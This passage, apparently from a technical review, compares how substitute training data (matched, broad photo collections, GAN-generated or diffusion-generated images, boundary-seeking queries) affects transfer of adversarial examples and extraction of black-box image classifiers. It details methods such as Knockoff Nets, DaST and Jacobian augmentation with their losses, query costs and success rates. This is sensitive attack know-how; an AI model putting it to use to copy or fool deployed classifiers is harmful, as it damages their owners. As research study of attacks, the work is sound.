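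Jalwana and colleagues also reversed the roles, using substitutes trained on ImageNet to attack models trained on the scraped pictures. They conclude that attacks transfer better when the two models have more similar numbers of classes. The results for both groups of four substitutes fit that conclusion. With three substitutes, however, the drop was 33.79 points for 2-class targets, 43.87 for 14-class targets and 27.31 for 24-class targets.

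The main evidence against a simple rule comes from an earlier paper, *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (Richards, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021). Richards and colleagues gave the substitute and the target the same architecture, number of classes and amount of training data. They then separately varied how many classes the two models shared and how many images they shared within those classes. They attacked with PGD and measured success as the drop in the target's accuracy on the shared classes.

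On CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, a 100-class reduction of ImageNet, success correlated strongly with the proportion of shared images (0.81 and 0.82). The correlation was only 0.32 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, and −0.43 on CIFAR-10. For shared classes, the correlation with success was 0.82 on Fashion-MNIST, 0.66 on CIFAR-10, 0.22 on Mini-ImageNet and −0.31 on CIFAR-100. Richards and colleagues have no explanation for the changes of sign, but they found that results on CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet varied more between runs when the models shared few classes, which makes it hard for an attacker to predict the outcome of any single attempt.

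These results weaken the claim that more overlap always helps, but they do not test substitute data from a different source. Even when the two models shared no images, both were trained on images from the same dataset. The negative correlation on CIFAR-10 therefore means that training on the target's own images gave no advantage there over training on similar ones. The perturbation budget was also large, at ε = 0.3. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is nearly five times the 16/255 common in tests on photographs, and a budget that large may hide differences between substitutes.

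An older experiment uses both different images and different class lists. *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2020) divided part of ImageNet into two sets, A and B, with 15 broad classes each. Ten of the classes have the same names in both sets but contain different kinds of object. For example, the birds in A include magpies and jays, while those in B include robins and chickadees. A third set, C, has 20 broad classes. The substitutes were ResNet-50 networks and the targets were DenseNet-121 networks, with a perturbation budget of 16/255.

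They compared two attacks, both aimed at a chosen wrong class. One was an ordinary iterative attack, which uses only the substitute's output. The other was a feature-level attack, which changes the image until several of the substitute's inner layers, as well as its output, produce values typical of the chosen class. The non-targeted rates below count any error that the resulting images caused.

| Substitute's data → target's data | Ordinary, non-targeted | Ordinary, targeted | Feature-level, non-targeted | Feature-level, targeted |
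|---|---|---|---|---|
| B → B | 33.5% | 21.4% | 81.8% | 78.5% |
| A → B | 37.8% | 11.7% | 77.0% | 63.1% |
| All of ImageNet → B | 16.4% | 3.3% | 48.8% | 36.3% |
| All of ImageNet → all of ImageNet | 44.7% | 3.0% | 90.9% | 57.9% |
| A → all of ImageNet | 29.2% | 0.9% | 59.3% | 12.6% |
| C → all of ImageNet | 35.3% | 2.7% | 81.1% | 23.9% |

Training the substitute on A's images instead of B's nearly halved the ordinary attack's targeted success rate but slightly raised its non-targeted rate. The choice of test images probably explains the rise. Inkawhich and colleagues attacked images from the substitute's validation set, so the images in the A → B test showed kinds of animals and vehicles the target had not trained on. On the shared classes, the target's accuracy was 88% on those images and 96% on its own. The researchers attacked only images that both models had classified correctly, but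 many of these may already have been close to the target's decision boundary.

A substitute trained on data like the target's can do better than one trained on a much larger collection that includes the target's own data. The substitute trained on all of ImageNet had learned from every image in B, but it did much worse against the B target than the substitute that had seen none of them. It lacked the target's coarse class list and had learned to separate one kind of bird from another, whereas the target only had to separate birds from fish, dogs and boats. When the feature-level attack used only the inner layers and not the output, its targeted success rose from 36.3% to 45.5%, which supports the paper's explanation that the two models' decision boundaries had different structures.

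Narrow substitutes also did badly against the full ImageNet target. Set A draws on 73 of ImageNet's classes and set C on 100, and the C substitute did better with both attacks. The targeted rates for these pairs need some caution, because an attack aimed at "dog" counted as a success only if the target chose one of the five breeds in the substitute's dog class.

### Targets trained to resist attacks

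The evidence so far concerns undefended targets. Some owners use adversarial training, which adds correctly labelled adversarial examples to the training data so that the model learns to resist them. In *DUMB and DUMBer* (2025), Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues repeated the DUMB experiment with such targets. They kept the 24 undefended substitutes for each task and ran about 130,000 tests against 240 targets, which covered nine kinds of adversarial training and an undefended baseline.

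In 20.53% of the tests, adversarial training made the target easier to fool. Only a shared architecture was clearly associated with fewer of these failures, since pairs of models that shared one made up a third of all pairs but 18.7% of the failures. Pairs with the same source made up half of all pairs and 51.9% of the failures, and pairs with the same balance made up a quarter of all pairs and 24.4% of the failures. The two cases in which both architecture and balance differed accounted for 60.7% of the failures, but they also contained half of all pairs, so this is weak evidence that mismatched substitutes are especially good at getting past the defence. Most failures were minor in practice, because 72.5% of them involved attacks that had originally succeeded less than about 20% of the time.

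The image source did matter on the men-or-women task: among attacks that had originally worked well, adversarial training removed much less of the success when the substitute's images came from the other search engine. Serrano and colleagues saw something similar with deepfakes. Training on examples from three attacks and five detectors cut the average success of attacks transferred between different detectors from 68.7% to 6.2% on FaceForensics++ images, but success rose slightly on Celeb-DF-V2 images, from 55.8% to 57.0%. Richards and colleagues hardened both the substitute and the target on Mini-ImageNet, which lowered the target's accuracy under attack by up to 5.9 points when the two had few classes in common. Adversarial training seems to protect best against attacks built from data like its own, so close resemblance may help an attacker less when the target has this defence.

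### Whether a better attack makes up for worse data

One objection to matching the target's data is that the attacker could improve the algorithm instead, which helped more in tests by Inkawhich and colleagues. The feature-level attack reached 63.1% targeted success without any shared images, while the ordinary attack reached 21.4% with the target's own training set.

The data still matters once the attacker has made that choice. With the feature-level attack held fixed, training the substitute on A's images instead of B's cut targeted success against the B target by 15.4 points. Against the A target, switching from A's images to B's cut it from 77.8% to 56.2%. The ordinary attack lost fewer points, 9.7 and 7.8, because it started from a lower success rate, but those losses were over 40% of its success, compared with 20% to 28% for the feature-level attack. The comparison may slightly favour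 matched data, since Inkawhich and colleagues chose which layers to attack by testing on a matched pair. Mamede and colleagues avoided that problem and also found that the attack with better overall transfer gained more points from shared training data.

An attack algorithm can also compensate for a mismatch in classes without compensating for a mismatch in images. Richards and colleagues modified PGD to hide random groups of the substitute's classes at each step. The perturbation then cannot depend on a single easy class, such as a similar breed of dog, that the target may not have. With this change, the number of shared classes made almost no difference to the attack's success on CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, but success still rose with the proportion of shared images.

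An attacker can also compensate for a mismatch by using many substitutes. For each image, Mamede and colleagues checked whether any adversarial example from a pool of detectors fooled the target. The pool excluded detectors that shared the target's architecture or its complete set of training fakes. On average, at least one example worked for 64.48% of the images. This is an upper limit, because an attacker would have to try the examples on the target to find one that works. The figure rose to 96.37% when the pool included every detector except the target itself, but that pool was both larger and more closely matched to the target.

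## The case for broad and varied data

An attacker has to know what the target's training data was to match it, and often they have no way to find out. Researchers who favour breadth think this matters less than it seems. Training constrains a substitute only at the inputs for which the attacker has recorded the target's output. The attacker should therefore record outputs for a wide range of inputs that covers all of the target's classes, even if none of those inputs resembles a training image. In the earlier linear example, a single input from outside the narrow set was enough to reveal the difference between the two classifiers.

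In the ideal case described in *DaST* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2020), the substitute gives the same outputs as the target on every possible input, and attacks crafted on it succeed as often as white-box attacks on the target. This holds exactly when the outputs are probabilities, because two functions that are equal everywhere also have equal gradients. If only the top labels match, the two models have the same decision boundaries, but their gradients may differ away from those boundaries.

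No attacker can come close to this ideal. DaST used at most 20 million queries, which is enough to try every black-or-white pattern of only 24 pixels, and an MNIST digit has 784. Choosing queries at random from pixel space does not help either, as Papernot and colleagues found with random noise. The attacker therefore has to choose something else to spread the queries over.

### Photographs of other things

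Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Knockoff Nets*, assumed an attacker who does not know the target's training data, its architecture or even what its classes mean. The attacker takes a large public collection of photographs, submits a sample of them to the target and records the class probabilities. They then train a substitute, the "knockoff", to reproduce those probabilities by minimising

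loss = −Σₖ p_T,k(x) · log p_S,k(x)

where p_T,k(x) and p_S,k(x) are the probabilities that the target and the substitute give to class k. The loss is lowest when the two lists match.

A photograph can help train a substitute model even if it shows none of the target model's classes. A bird classifier given a picture of a dog still divides its probability among bird species, based on the visual features it has learned to associate with each.

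Orekondy and colleagues tested this on four targets, which classified everyday objects, bird species, indoor scenes and the severity of diabetic eye disease. They queried the targets with images from ImageNet and from a 550,000-image subset of OpenImages, a collection of Flickr photographs. The table gives accuracy on each target's own test images. The substitutes in the last four rows were trained with 60,000 queries.

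| Images used as queries | Objects (256 classes) | Birds (200) | Indoor scenes (67) | Eye disease (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the target itself) | 78.8% | 76.5% | 74.9% | 58.1% |
| Target's own training images | 82.6% | 70.3% | 74.4% | 54.3% |
| ImageNet, random choice | 75.4% | 68.0% | 66.5% | 47.7% |
| OpenImages, random choice | 73.6% | 65.6% | 69.9% | 47.0% |
| ImageNet, adaptive choice | 76.2% | 69.7% | 69.9% | 44.6% |
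| OpenImages, adaptive choice | 74.2% | 70.1% | 70.2% | 47.7% |

Substitutes trained on randomly chosen photographs reached between 81% and 96% of their targets' accuracy. The choice of photo collection made little difference, and Orekondy and colleagues concluded that "any large diverse set of images makes for a good transfer set". The eye-disease target supports this most clearly, because it had no classes in common with either collection and guessing would have scored about 20%.

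The results for the bird target are better evidence that resemblance matters. Its training set has only about 6,000 pictures, yet substitutes trained on the target's outputs for those pictures did better than substitutes trained on 60,000 random photographs from either collection.

Choosing images at random also uses queries on irrelevant ones, so Orekondy and colleagues added an adaptive strategy. It arranges the collection's own categories in a tree, draws a category, submits some of its images to the target, and then uses a reward to adjust the chance of drawing that category again. One reward favours images that the target classifies confidently, measured by the gap between its two highest probabilities. Another favours variety in the predicted classes, and a third favours images on which the substitute does not yet match the target.

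The adaptive strategy was very efficient when the collection included the target's own training images. On birds, it needed 10,000 queries to match what random choice achieved with 60,000. With the public collections alone, it gained at most 4.5 points, and with ImageNet it did worse than random choice on eye disease. The eye-disease target gave confident predictions for every image, so the confidence reward carried little information.

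Against the bird classifier, the strategy learned to choose mostly birds and other animals from ImageNet. This complicates the argument for breadth, because it suggests that a broad collection was useful partly because it contained relevant images for the strategy to select. Rewarding the choice of images that the target classified with low confidence, a common way to select examples for labelling, worked less well because most of those images were unrelated to the target's task.

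ImageNet also overlapped more with these targets' training than the class lists suggest, because all four targets and their substitutes started from networks pretrained on it. Mamede and colleagues later found that shared pretraining helps attacks transfer between deepfake detectors. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) re-examined Knockoff Nets and found, according to the later survey *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), that the method worked despite a difference in architecture, provided that both models were pretrained.

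The method also depends on probabilities. With ImageNet queries against the object classifier, substitutes trained on only the top label reached 76% to 84% of the accuracy of those trained on full probabilities. Training on the two highest probabilities raised this to 91%, and training on all of them, rounded to two decimal places, raised it to 99%.

These results are all accuracies. Orekondy and colleagues aimed to copy the target and did not craft adversarial examples on the copy, so their experiments support breadth as a way to copy a classifier and only indirectly as a way to attack one. Knockoff Nets remains a standard copying method. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses it with adaptive sampling, but the attacker's inputs are a held-out fifth of the target's own dataset, which removes the mismatch between the attacker's data and the target's that made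 the original experiment interesting.

### Generating the queries

DaST is a form of data-free training, in which the attacker trains the substitute only on generated inputs that the target has labelled. Zhou and colleagues adapted the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network generates images and a second, trained against it, tries to distinguish them from real ones. DaST uses no real images, and the substitute takes the place of the second network.

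Each round of training has four steps:

1. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image x̂.
2. The attacker submits x̂ to the target and records the answer.
3. The attacker updates the substitute to bring its output on x̂ closer to the target's.
4. The attacker updates the generator to produce images on which the two models differ more.

The third and fourth steps use the same measure of disagreement, d. Write CE(p, n) for the cross-entropy −log pₙ, which is large when the probabilities p give class n little weight. Then

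label-only access: d = CE(p_S(x̂), T(x̂))

probability access: d = ‖p_T(x̂) − p_S(x̂)‖

The substitute's loss is d, and the generator's loss is e^(−d), which equals 1 when the models agree perfectly and falls towards 0 as they diverge. Zhou and colleagues chose the exponential form to keep training stable. Its slope flattens as d grows, so increasing an already large disagreement barely lowers the generator's loss.

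In principle, this directs each query to a place where the substitute still has something to learn. In practice, a generator with no real images to imitate can settle on a small range of outputs that the target assigns to only a few classes, and the substitute then learns nothing about the others. Zhou and colleagues therefore gave the generator a separate branch for each class, followed by layers that all the branches share. In each round they pick a class n at random and pass z through branch n. They also added a label-control loss, which penalises the generator if the result does not belong to class n:

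L_C = CE(p_T(G(z, n)), n)

A black-box attacker can compute the value of this loss but cannot train the generator with it, because that requires the target's gradient. Zhou and colleagues replaced the target with the substitute, whose gradients the attacker has, on the grounds that the outputs of the two models converge during training. The generator's full loss is then

L_G = e^(−d) + α · CE(p_S(G(z, n)), n), with α = 0.2

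This replacement causes a problem early in training, when the substitute predicts the target's labels poorly. Branch n then learns to produce images that the substitute assigns to class n, even if the target assigns them to other classes. The first term is low when the two models label an image differently, and the second is low when the substitute labels it n, so a branch can lower both by producing images that the substitute labels n and the target does not. These images are useful for training the substitute, but they do not guarantee that the target's labels are evenly spread.

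The disagreement d also depends on the target's output, and the paper does not explain how to obtain that part of the gradient. One option is to treat the target's output as a constant and use only the substitute's gradient. Data-Free Model Extraction (DFME), a later method by Truong and colleagues, approximates the target's gradient instead.

Zhou and colleagues tested DaST on an MNIST and a CIFAR-10 classifier. The table gives success rates with BIM, usually the strongest of the four attack algorithms they tried.

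| Access to the target | MNIST, non-targeted | MNIST, targeted | CIFAR-10, non-targeted | CIFAR-10, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 96.36% | 57.22% | 59.71% | 20.22% |
| Top label only | 64.61% | 29.18% | 28.42% | 15.26% |

These are high rates for an attacker who started with no images, especially on CIFAR-10, where the substitutes classified at most a quarter of the test images correctly. But the substitute's architecture had a large effect. Against the same CIFAR-10 target, a VGG-16, the BIM success rate with probability access was 93.13% from a VGG-13 substitute, 59.71% from a ResNet-50 and 31.70% from a ResNet-18. With FGSM, the VGG-13 did worst of the three, at 6.87%. The data were generated the same way in every case, so breadth alone cannot explain the results.

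### Keeping the generated images varied

In *Delving into Data*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2021) make the most direct case for broad training data. They question whether real images are the best data for training a substitute, even when an attacker can get them, and argue that real datasets are too small and uniform for it to learn the target's behaviour. They also think DaST's images are not varied enough. In plots of the target's internal features, these images were bunched in one part of the feature space, with little separation between classes.

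Their Diverse Data Generation module keeps DaST's two generator losses and makes three additions. The first replaces the separate branches with a single generator that receives the class at every stage. The attacker converts class i into a list of trainable numbers e(i), called an embedding, and two small layers compute a scale σ(i) and a shift μ(i) from it. The generator builds the image in five blocks, and each block applies both:

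x̂ₜ = DeConv(x̂ₜ₋₁) · σ(i) + μ(i)

Here x̂ₜ is the output of block t, and DeConv is a layer that enlarges a coarse image into a finer one. If a generator receives the class only once, alongside the noise, it can learn to ignore the class and make nearly the same image for all of them. Rescaling every block by class makes the class harder to ignore. It also avoids building a separate branch for each class, of which Tiny ImageNet has 200.

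The second addition guards against repetition within a class. A reconstruction network R receives the finished image and tries to recover the noise z(i) and the class embedding that produced it. Its estimates are z_r(i) and e_r(i), and the loss is

L_rec = Σᵢ [ ‖z_r(i) − z(i)‖₁ + CE(f(e_r(i), e), i) ]

The first term adds up the errors in the recovered noise. In the second, f compares the recovered embedding with every class's embedding by cosine similarity and converts the similarities into probabilities. If the generator made the same image from two different noise inputs, R could not recover both, and the loss would stay high. The generator can lower the loss only by letting the noise visibly affect the image.

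The third addition separates the classes from one another. The attacker generates a batch of images from different classes, runs them through the substitute and computes the cosine similarity of the outputs for every pair. These similarities form a matrix O, which ideally has 1s on the diagonal, where each image meets itself, and 0s elsewhere. Writing I for that ideal matrix,

L_div = ‖ upper triangle of (O − I) ‖₂

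The loss uses only the part above the diagonal because the matrix is symmetric. Suppose a batch has three classes, and the substitute's pairwise similarities for them are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. Their squares are 0.81, 0.04 and 0.01, so nearly all of the loss comes from the most similar pair, and training mainly pushes those two classes apart.

Wang and colleagues compared the complete method with Knockoff Nets and DaST, using PGD with a perturbation budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. Their results for three of the nine targets, with probability access, are below.

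| Target | Goal | Knockoff Nets | DaST | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | Non-targeted | 31.58% | 32.45% | 42.31% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | Targeted | 16.92% | 16.28% | 29.89% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | Non-targeted | 29.55% | 26.18% | 39.29% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | Targeted | 22.37% | 15.81% | 21.44% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Non-targeted | 29.99% | 28.81% | 34.28% |
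| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Targeted | 15.26% | 13.92% | 19.37% |

The new method beat DaST in every row, by 5 to 14 points, but Knockoff Nets was slightly ahead of it in the targeted attack on CIFAR-100. Real photographs and DaST's generated images produced similar success rates in non-targeted attacks, so neither source had a general advantage in these results.

More varied data explains only part of the gain over DaST, because the complete method also trains the substitute on adversarial examples near its own decision boundary. On a VGG-19 target trained on CIFAR-100, non-targeted attacks succeeded 27.39% of the time with DaST, 31.27% with the new generator without that extra training, and 35.48% with the complete method, so the generator accounts for about half of the improvement.

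Wang and colleagues do not report how many queries they used, so it is unclear whether their method learned more from each query or simply made more queries. Zhang, Li and colleagues, whose own method is described below, compared several methods at equal query budgets, including DaST and one labelled "Del", which appears to be Wang and colleagues' method. On CIFAR-10, with 250,000 label-only queries, Del did better than DaST in non-targeted PGD attacks (30.34% against 26.99%) and worse with BIM (30.45% against 34.43%). On MNIST, the two were almost equal with BIM even after 10 million queries, at 38.65% and 38.58%. The advantage of generating more varied data may therefore depend on the settings or require more queries.

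### What the search costs

The main objection is that exploring the input space wastes queries. DaST's attack on a tutorial MNIST model, which Zhou and colleagues had deployed on Microsoft Azure, took 2 million queries to converge when the model returned probabilities and 20 million when it returned only labels. Orekondy and colleagues priced commercial image recognition at $1 to $2 per thousand queries. At that rate, 20 million queries would cost $20,000 to $40,000, compared with $60 to $120 for the 60,000 queries in their own experiments. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) likewise reports that Knockoff Nets needs thousands of queries, while DFME and MAZE, another generator-based method, need millions.

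Zhou and colleagues reply that the attacker makes the 20 million training queries only once. On the Azure model, a direct attack that sees only labels succeeded every time but needed about 671 queries per example. At that rate, the direct attack would use 20 million queries after about 30,000 adversarial examples, so training a substitute saves queries only for an attacker who wants to alter more images than that.

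A better reply is to change how the generator learns. *Towards Efficient Data Free Black-box Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) traced the waste to the contest between generator and substitute. Without the target's gradients, an attacker cannot accurately measure how the disagreement between substitute and target changes with the image, so the generator trains on a poor signal. In the paper's tests of DaST, both losses oscillated, the substitute's accuracy stayed near 10%, and its attack success gradually fell. DFME was steadier, but its substitute soon matched the target on nearly all the generated images while remaining inaccurate on real ones. This suggests that the generated images had become too repetitive to improve the substitute further.

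Their method drops the contest. The attacker picks labels ŷ at random, softens them slightly, and trains the generator to make images that the substitute assigns to those labels:

L_G = CE(p_S(x̂), ŷ) + α · L_H

The second term, L_H, is lowest when the substitute's average prediction over a batch gives every class the same probability, and it rises if the images all shift towards one class. Neither term involves the target, so generating images uses no queries. The attacker then submits the images to the target and trains the substitute on the outputs, giving extra weight to images that indicate where the two models' decision boundaries lie. Each round restarts the generator from random weights, so a tendency to produce a narrow range of images cannot carry over from the previous round.

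This method needed far fewer queries than DaST or DFME. On MNIST, with label-only access and non-targeted BIM, it succeeded 95.91% of the time after 10,000 queries, while DaST succeeded 38.58% of the time after 10 million. On CIFAR-10, it reached 98.0% with 60,000 queries, while DFME needed about 4 million to reach 97.8%. Enough queries can apparently make up for a poorly directed search, at least when the method estimates the target's gradient.

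The method of Zhang and colleagues is better evidence for covering all the classes than for imitating the target's training images. They describe their aim as generating data close to the target's training distribution, but the generator is trained without real images, and nothing in its loss measures closeness to one. The loss only favors images that the substitute can classify and that are spread evenly over the classes.

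### Pictures made from class names

A more recent way to save queries is to use a generator that someone else has already trained. Diffusion models produce images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, usually guided by a written description. In *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used one called Stable Diffusion to build a training set from the names of the target's classes. They consider an earlier diffusion-based attack by Shao and colleagues (2023) impractical because it queries the target extensively.

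For each dataset, they generated 200,000 images from prompts of the form "a photo of a" followed by a class name, and shrank them to the target's input size. They first trained the substitute on these images using the class names as labels, which required no queries. They then submitted each image in a class-balanced subset to the target once, and continued training on the labels it returned. With 150,000 queries, the target labelled up to three quarters of the images.

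On CIFAR-10, with that query budget, label-only access and a perturbation budget of 8/255, non-targeted PGD attacks succeeded 66.78% of the time, compared with 49.44% for the next best method, by Zhang and colleagues, and 8.05% for DaST. The lead was larger in targeted attacks, which succeeded 66.87% of the time, compared with 22.5% for Zhang and colleagues' method and 3.64% for DaST. With access to the target model's probabilities, the non-targeted success rate rose to 98.63%.

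Shi and colleagues attribute the result to the diversity and quality of the images. They also argue mathematically that training on such images reduces the number of queries an attack needs, but they assume that attacks from the resulting substitute transfer at least as well as those from one trained on real data, which is the point in dispute.

The experiment does not test breadth alone, because the prompts give the attacker two other advantages. The class names reveal the target's purpose, which Orekondy and colleagues assumed their attacker would not know. Stable Diffusion was also trained on a huge number of real pictures, so the prompt "a photo of a church" produces an image much like those used to train a church classifier. Most of the CIFAR-10 substitute's accuracy came from the prompts. It classified 80.6% of test images correctly before its first query and 87.86% after 200,000 queries.

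The target's answers contributed more to the attacks. Increasing the number of queries from 10,000 to 200,000 raised the success rate of non-targeted BIM attacks on CIFAR-10 from 68.79% to 99.32%, although accuracy improved by less than 4 points. These rates are well above the label-only results, so the attacker presumably had access to probabilities. This is some of the better evidence for the principle behind breadth, since only the number of answers changed and not the pool of images.

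It is uncertain whether diffusion images beat the best trained generator. Both papers report non-targeted PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 with label-only access and a perturbation budget of 8/255, but their results for the older methods differ.

| Method | Zhang and colleagues' test, 250,000 queries | Shi and colleagues' test, 150,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Knockoff Nets | 30.68% | 7.05% |
| DaST | 26.99% | 8.05% |
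| DFME | 40.51% | 17.75% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 99.41% | 49.44% |
| Shi and colleagues | not tested | 66.78% |

Zhang and colleagues reported 98.0% with BIM after 60,000 queries, whereas Shi and colleagues measured 55.43% with BIM for the same method after 150,000, so the smaller query budget in the second test cannot explain the gap. Differences in the target networks or in how carefully each team tuned its rivals' methods could explain it. If the original figures are right, an attacker with no photographs and no class names can do better under label-only access than one with 200,000 realistic pictures.

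## The case for data near the decision boundary

A broad set of queries returns many labels that the substitute could have predicted. Once it has learned to recognise trucks, for example, another clear photograph of a truck improves it very little. An image halfway between a truck and a car is more useful, because the target's label shows which side of the decision boundary the image is on. Researchers who favour boundary data expect attacks to transfer better from a substitute whose boundary closely matches the target's.

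### Searching for a threshold

The advantage is easiest to calculate in one dimension. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the target labels them "low" below some threshold and "high" above it, with the threshold equally likely to be anywhere in that range. An attacker who submits ten random numbers learns only that the threshold lies between the largest "low" and the smallest "high". The ten numbers and the threshold make eleven random points, which divide the interval into twelve pieces with an average length of 1/12. The gap between the largest "low" and the smallest "high" consists of the two pieces that touch the threshold, so its expected length is 2/12, or about 0.17.

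A second attacker waits for each answer before choosing the next query. They submit 0.5, then keep submitting the midpoint of the interval that must contain the threshold. Ten queries leave a gap of 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.001. The first attacker's random numbers leave an expected gap of 2/(n + 2) after n queries, so matching that would take about 2,000 queries.

Computer scientists call this way of choosing examples active learning. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, pointed out that copying a model through queries is the same problem, with the target supplying the labels. They review the known results for a linear separator in d dimensions, the kind of classifier in the margin formula. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, these numbers of labelled examples are enough to bring the share of misclassified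 inputs below r:

randomly drawn examples: (d/r) · log(1/r)

actively chosen examples: d · log(1/r)

At r = 0.01, choosing the examples cuts the number needed by a factor of about 100. In the second formula, the factor log(1/r) is the number of examples used in one search by halving. The learner needs about d such searches because each finds one boundary point, which gives one equation, w·x = 0, for a weight vector with d entries.

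An attacker can also invent inputs instead of picking them from a collection. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite an algorithm that, in experiments, brought the copy's weights v within a distance r of the target's weights w after about 2d · log(1/r) queries. This kind of error bears directly on transfer, because for vectors of length 1

cos θ = 1 − ‖v − w‖²/2

At r = 0.1, gradient alignment is at least 0.995. With natural logarithms, the formula gives about 14,000 queries for a linear classifier of CIFAR-10 images (d = 3,072).

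These results do not carry over directly to deep networks. The guarantee for chosen examples assumes that the target is a linear separator, that the learner knows this, and that every label is correct. It also needs assumptions about the inputs, for example that their distribution is log-concave, which roughly means that it has a single peak, like a bell curve. Photographs of many classes are more likely to form separate clusters. More importantly, a network's boundary can curve. A few thousand boundary points determine the whole of a flat boundary but only the nearby parts of a curved one, and an attacker doesn't know how many parts there are to sample.

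### Jacobian-based augmentation

The method that Papernot and colleagues used to expand their small sets of digits was the first practical attempt to choose a substitute's queries in this spirit. It works as follows:

1. The attacker collects a small starting set of images.
2. The target labels every image in the set.
3. The attacker trains a substitute from scratch on the labelled set.
4. For each image x, the attacker computes how the substitute's probability for the target's label k changes with each pixel, and uses the signs of those changes to make a new image.
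5. The attacker adds the new images to the set and returns to step 2.

The new image in step 4 is

x_new = x + λ · sign(∇ₓ p_S,k(x)), with k = T(x)

where λ is the step size, 0.1 in the main experiments. The derivatives of all the outputs with respect to all the pixels form a table called the Jacobian matrix, which gives the method its name. Papernot and colleagues reasoned that the target's behaviour is hardest to capture in the directions where the model's output varies most, so those directions need more labelled examples.

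The training set doubles in every round, so six rounds turned the 100 hand-drawn digits into 6,400 images and the 150 MNIST digits into 9,600. The MNIST-based substitute improved mostly in the early rounds. It classified 24.86% of test digits correctly before any augmentation, 74.86% after three rounds and 81.20% after six, so the last 8,400 queries added about 6 percentage points. The hand-drawn substitute improved more slowly, from 18.70% to 67.00%, and was still improving at the end.

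To stop the doubling, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) applies reservoir sampling, a way of drawing a fixed number of items at random from a list. After σ ordinary rounds, the attacker augments only κ randomly chosen images per round. Starting from n images, the total number of queries after ρ rounds falls from n · 2^ρ to

n · 2^σ + κ(ρ − σ)

With n = 100, σ = 3, κ = 400 and ρ = 6, for example, the total is 2,000 instead of 6,400. *Transferability in Machine Learning* reports success rates of 96.19% against a classifier hosted by Amazon and 88.94% against one hosted by Google, using logistic regression substitutes trained with 800 queries.

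Two results from Papernot and colleagues' experiments suggest that the position of the training data affects transfer in ways that can't be seen from the substitute's accuracy. Tripling the step size to 0.3 changed the substitute's accuracy by no more than 3% but cut transfer from 22.35% to 10.82% at a perturbation budget of 0.25. On a set of German traffic signs with 43 classes, a substitute with 60.12% accuracy produced attacks that transferred at least as well as those from two substitutes with 71.42% accuracy.

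It is less clear that the method places its data near a boundary. Because the formula has a plus sign, each step raises the substitute's probability for the label the target has already given, which if anything moves the image deeper into its class. A minus sign would move it towards the boundary, and Papernot and colleagues found that switching the sign every few rounds made the substitute approximate the target better. But they suggested that switching helped because repeated steps in one direction push pixels out of their valid range. Random noise, the alternative they tried without success, differs from augmented digits in far more than its distance from a boundary, so the experiments do not isolate the effect of closeness.

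Jacobian-based augmentation also lost its advantage over other real-image methods on harder tasks. In Wang and colleagues' tests against a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, its non-targeted attacks succeeded 30.19% of the time when the attacker could see the target's output probabilities, compared with 31.58% for Knockoff Nets, which uses a broad set of photographs.

### Training on attacks against the substitute

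Wang and colleagues seek out the boundary more directly. Besides their Diverse Data Generation module, their method has a second part, called Adversarial Substitute Training. In each round, the generator makes a batch of images, and the attacker runs a white-box attack on the current substitute to find a small change δ for each image x̂. In the paper's formulation, the attack minimises

‖δ‖ + λ · L(x̂ + δ, j)

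where L is low when the substitute assigns the altered image to a wrong class j. The first term keeps the change small, so the result should land just across the substitute's boundary. The target then labels both the original images and the altered ones, and the attacker trains the substitute to match its answers on all of them. The generator's loss also includes a term for the altered images.

Adding this step raised attack success by 1.4 to 5.3 percentage points in the paper's ablations. It also doubles the number of images the target has to label in each round. Wang and colleagues do not compare it with generating twice as many ordinary images, so some of the gain may come from the extra labels.

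The choice of attack is also informative. By default they used PGD, which keeps increasing the substitute's loss after the image has crossed the boundary. PGD examples are therefore close to the boundary in pixel distance, but the substitute may classify them with great confidence. On MNIST, Wang and colleagues replaced PGD with the cruder, single-step FGSM. They concluded that the choice makes little difference, but their own figures for targeted attacks with probability access do not fit that conclusion:

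| Attack used on the target | Substitute trained on PGD examples | Substitute trained on FGSM examples |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 29.48% | 50.82% |
| BIM | 44.82% | 67.29% |
| PGD | 39.29% | 52.77% |
| C&W | 28.57% | 49.38% |

The paper's main results give 59.29% for what appears to be the same experiment as the 39.29% here, so one figure may be a misprint. FGSM still leads by more than 20 points in the other three rows. In non-targeted attacks, neither choice was consistently better. Following the substitute's boundary more precisely does not explain why the FGSM examples were useful.

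### Whose boundary the queries are near

An attacker who generates points this way uses the substitute's boundary as a guide to the target's, and early in training the two may be far apart. The usual reply is that the target's label is informative either way. Suppose both models label an image a truck, and a small change makes the substitute label it a car. If the target also labels the changed image a car, its boundary crosses the short path between the two images too. If the target still labels it a truck, the substitute's boundary is in the wrong place, and training on that label will move it.

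The search for a threshold supports this reply. A sensible substitute would put its threshold in the middle of the remaining gap, which is where the next halving query goes. In one dimension, then, the ideal search always queries the substitute's boundary, and the two boundaries get closer with each answer.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues found the same advantage on a harder problem, copying support vector machines with curved boundaries. A 2016 method by Tramèr, Zhang and others located points on the target's boundary by line search, which takes several queries per point. Chandrasekaran and colleagues generated random points, picked the one closest to the boundary of their current copy, and queried the target only on that point. This was 5 to 224 times more efficient. For decision trees and other models with step-like outputs, their active-learning method was only about as efficient as the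 earlier one.

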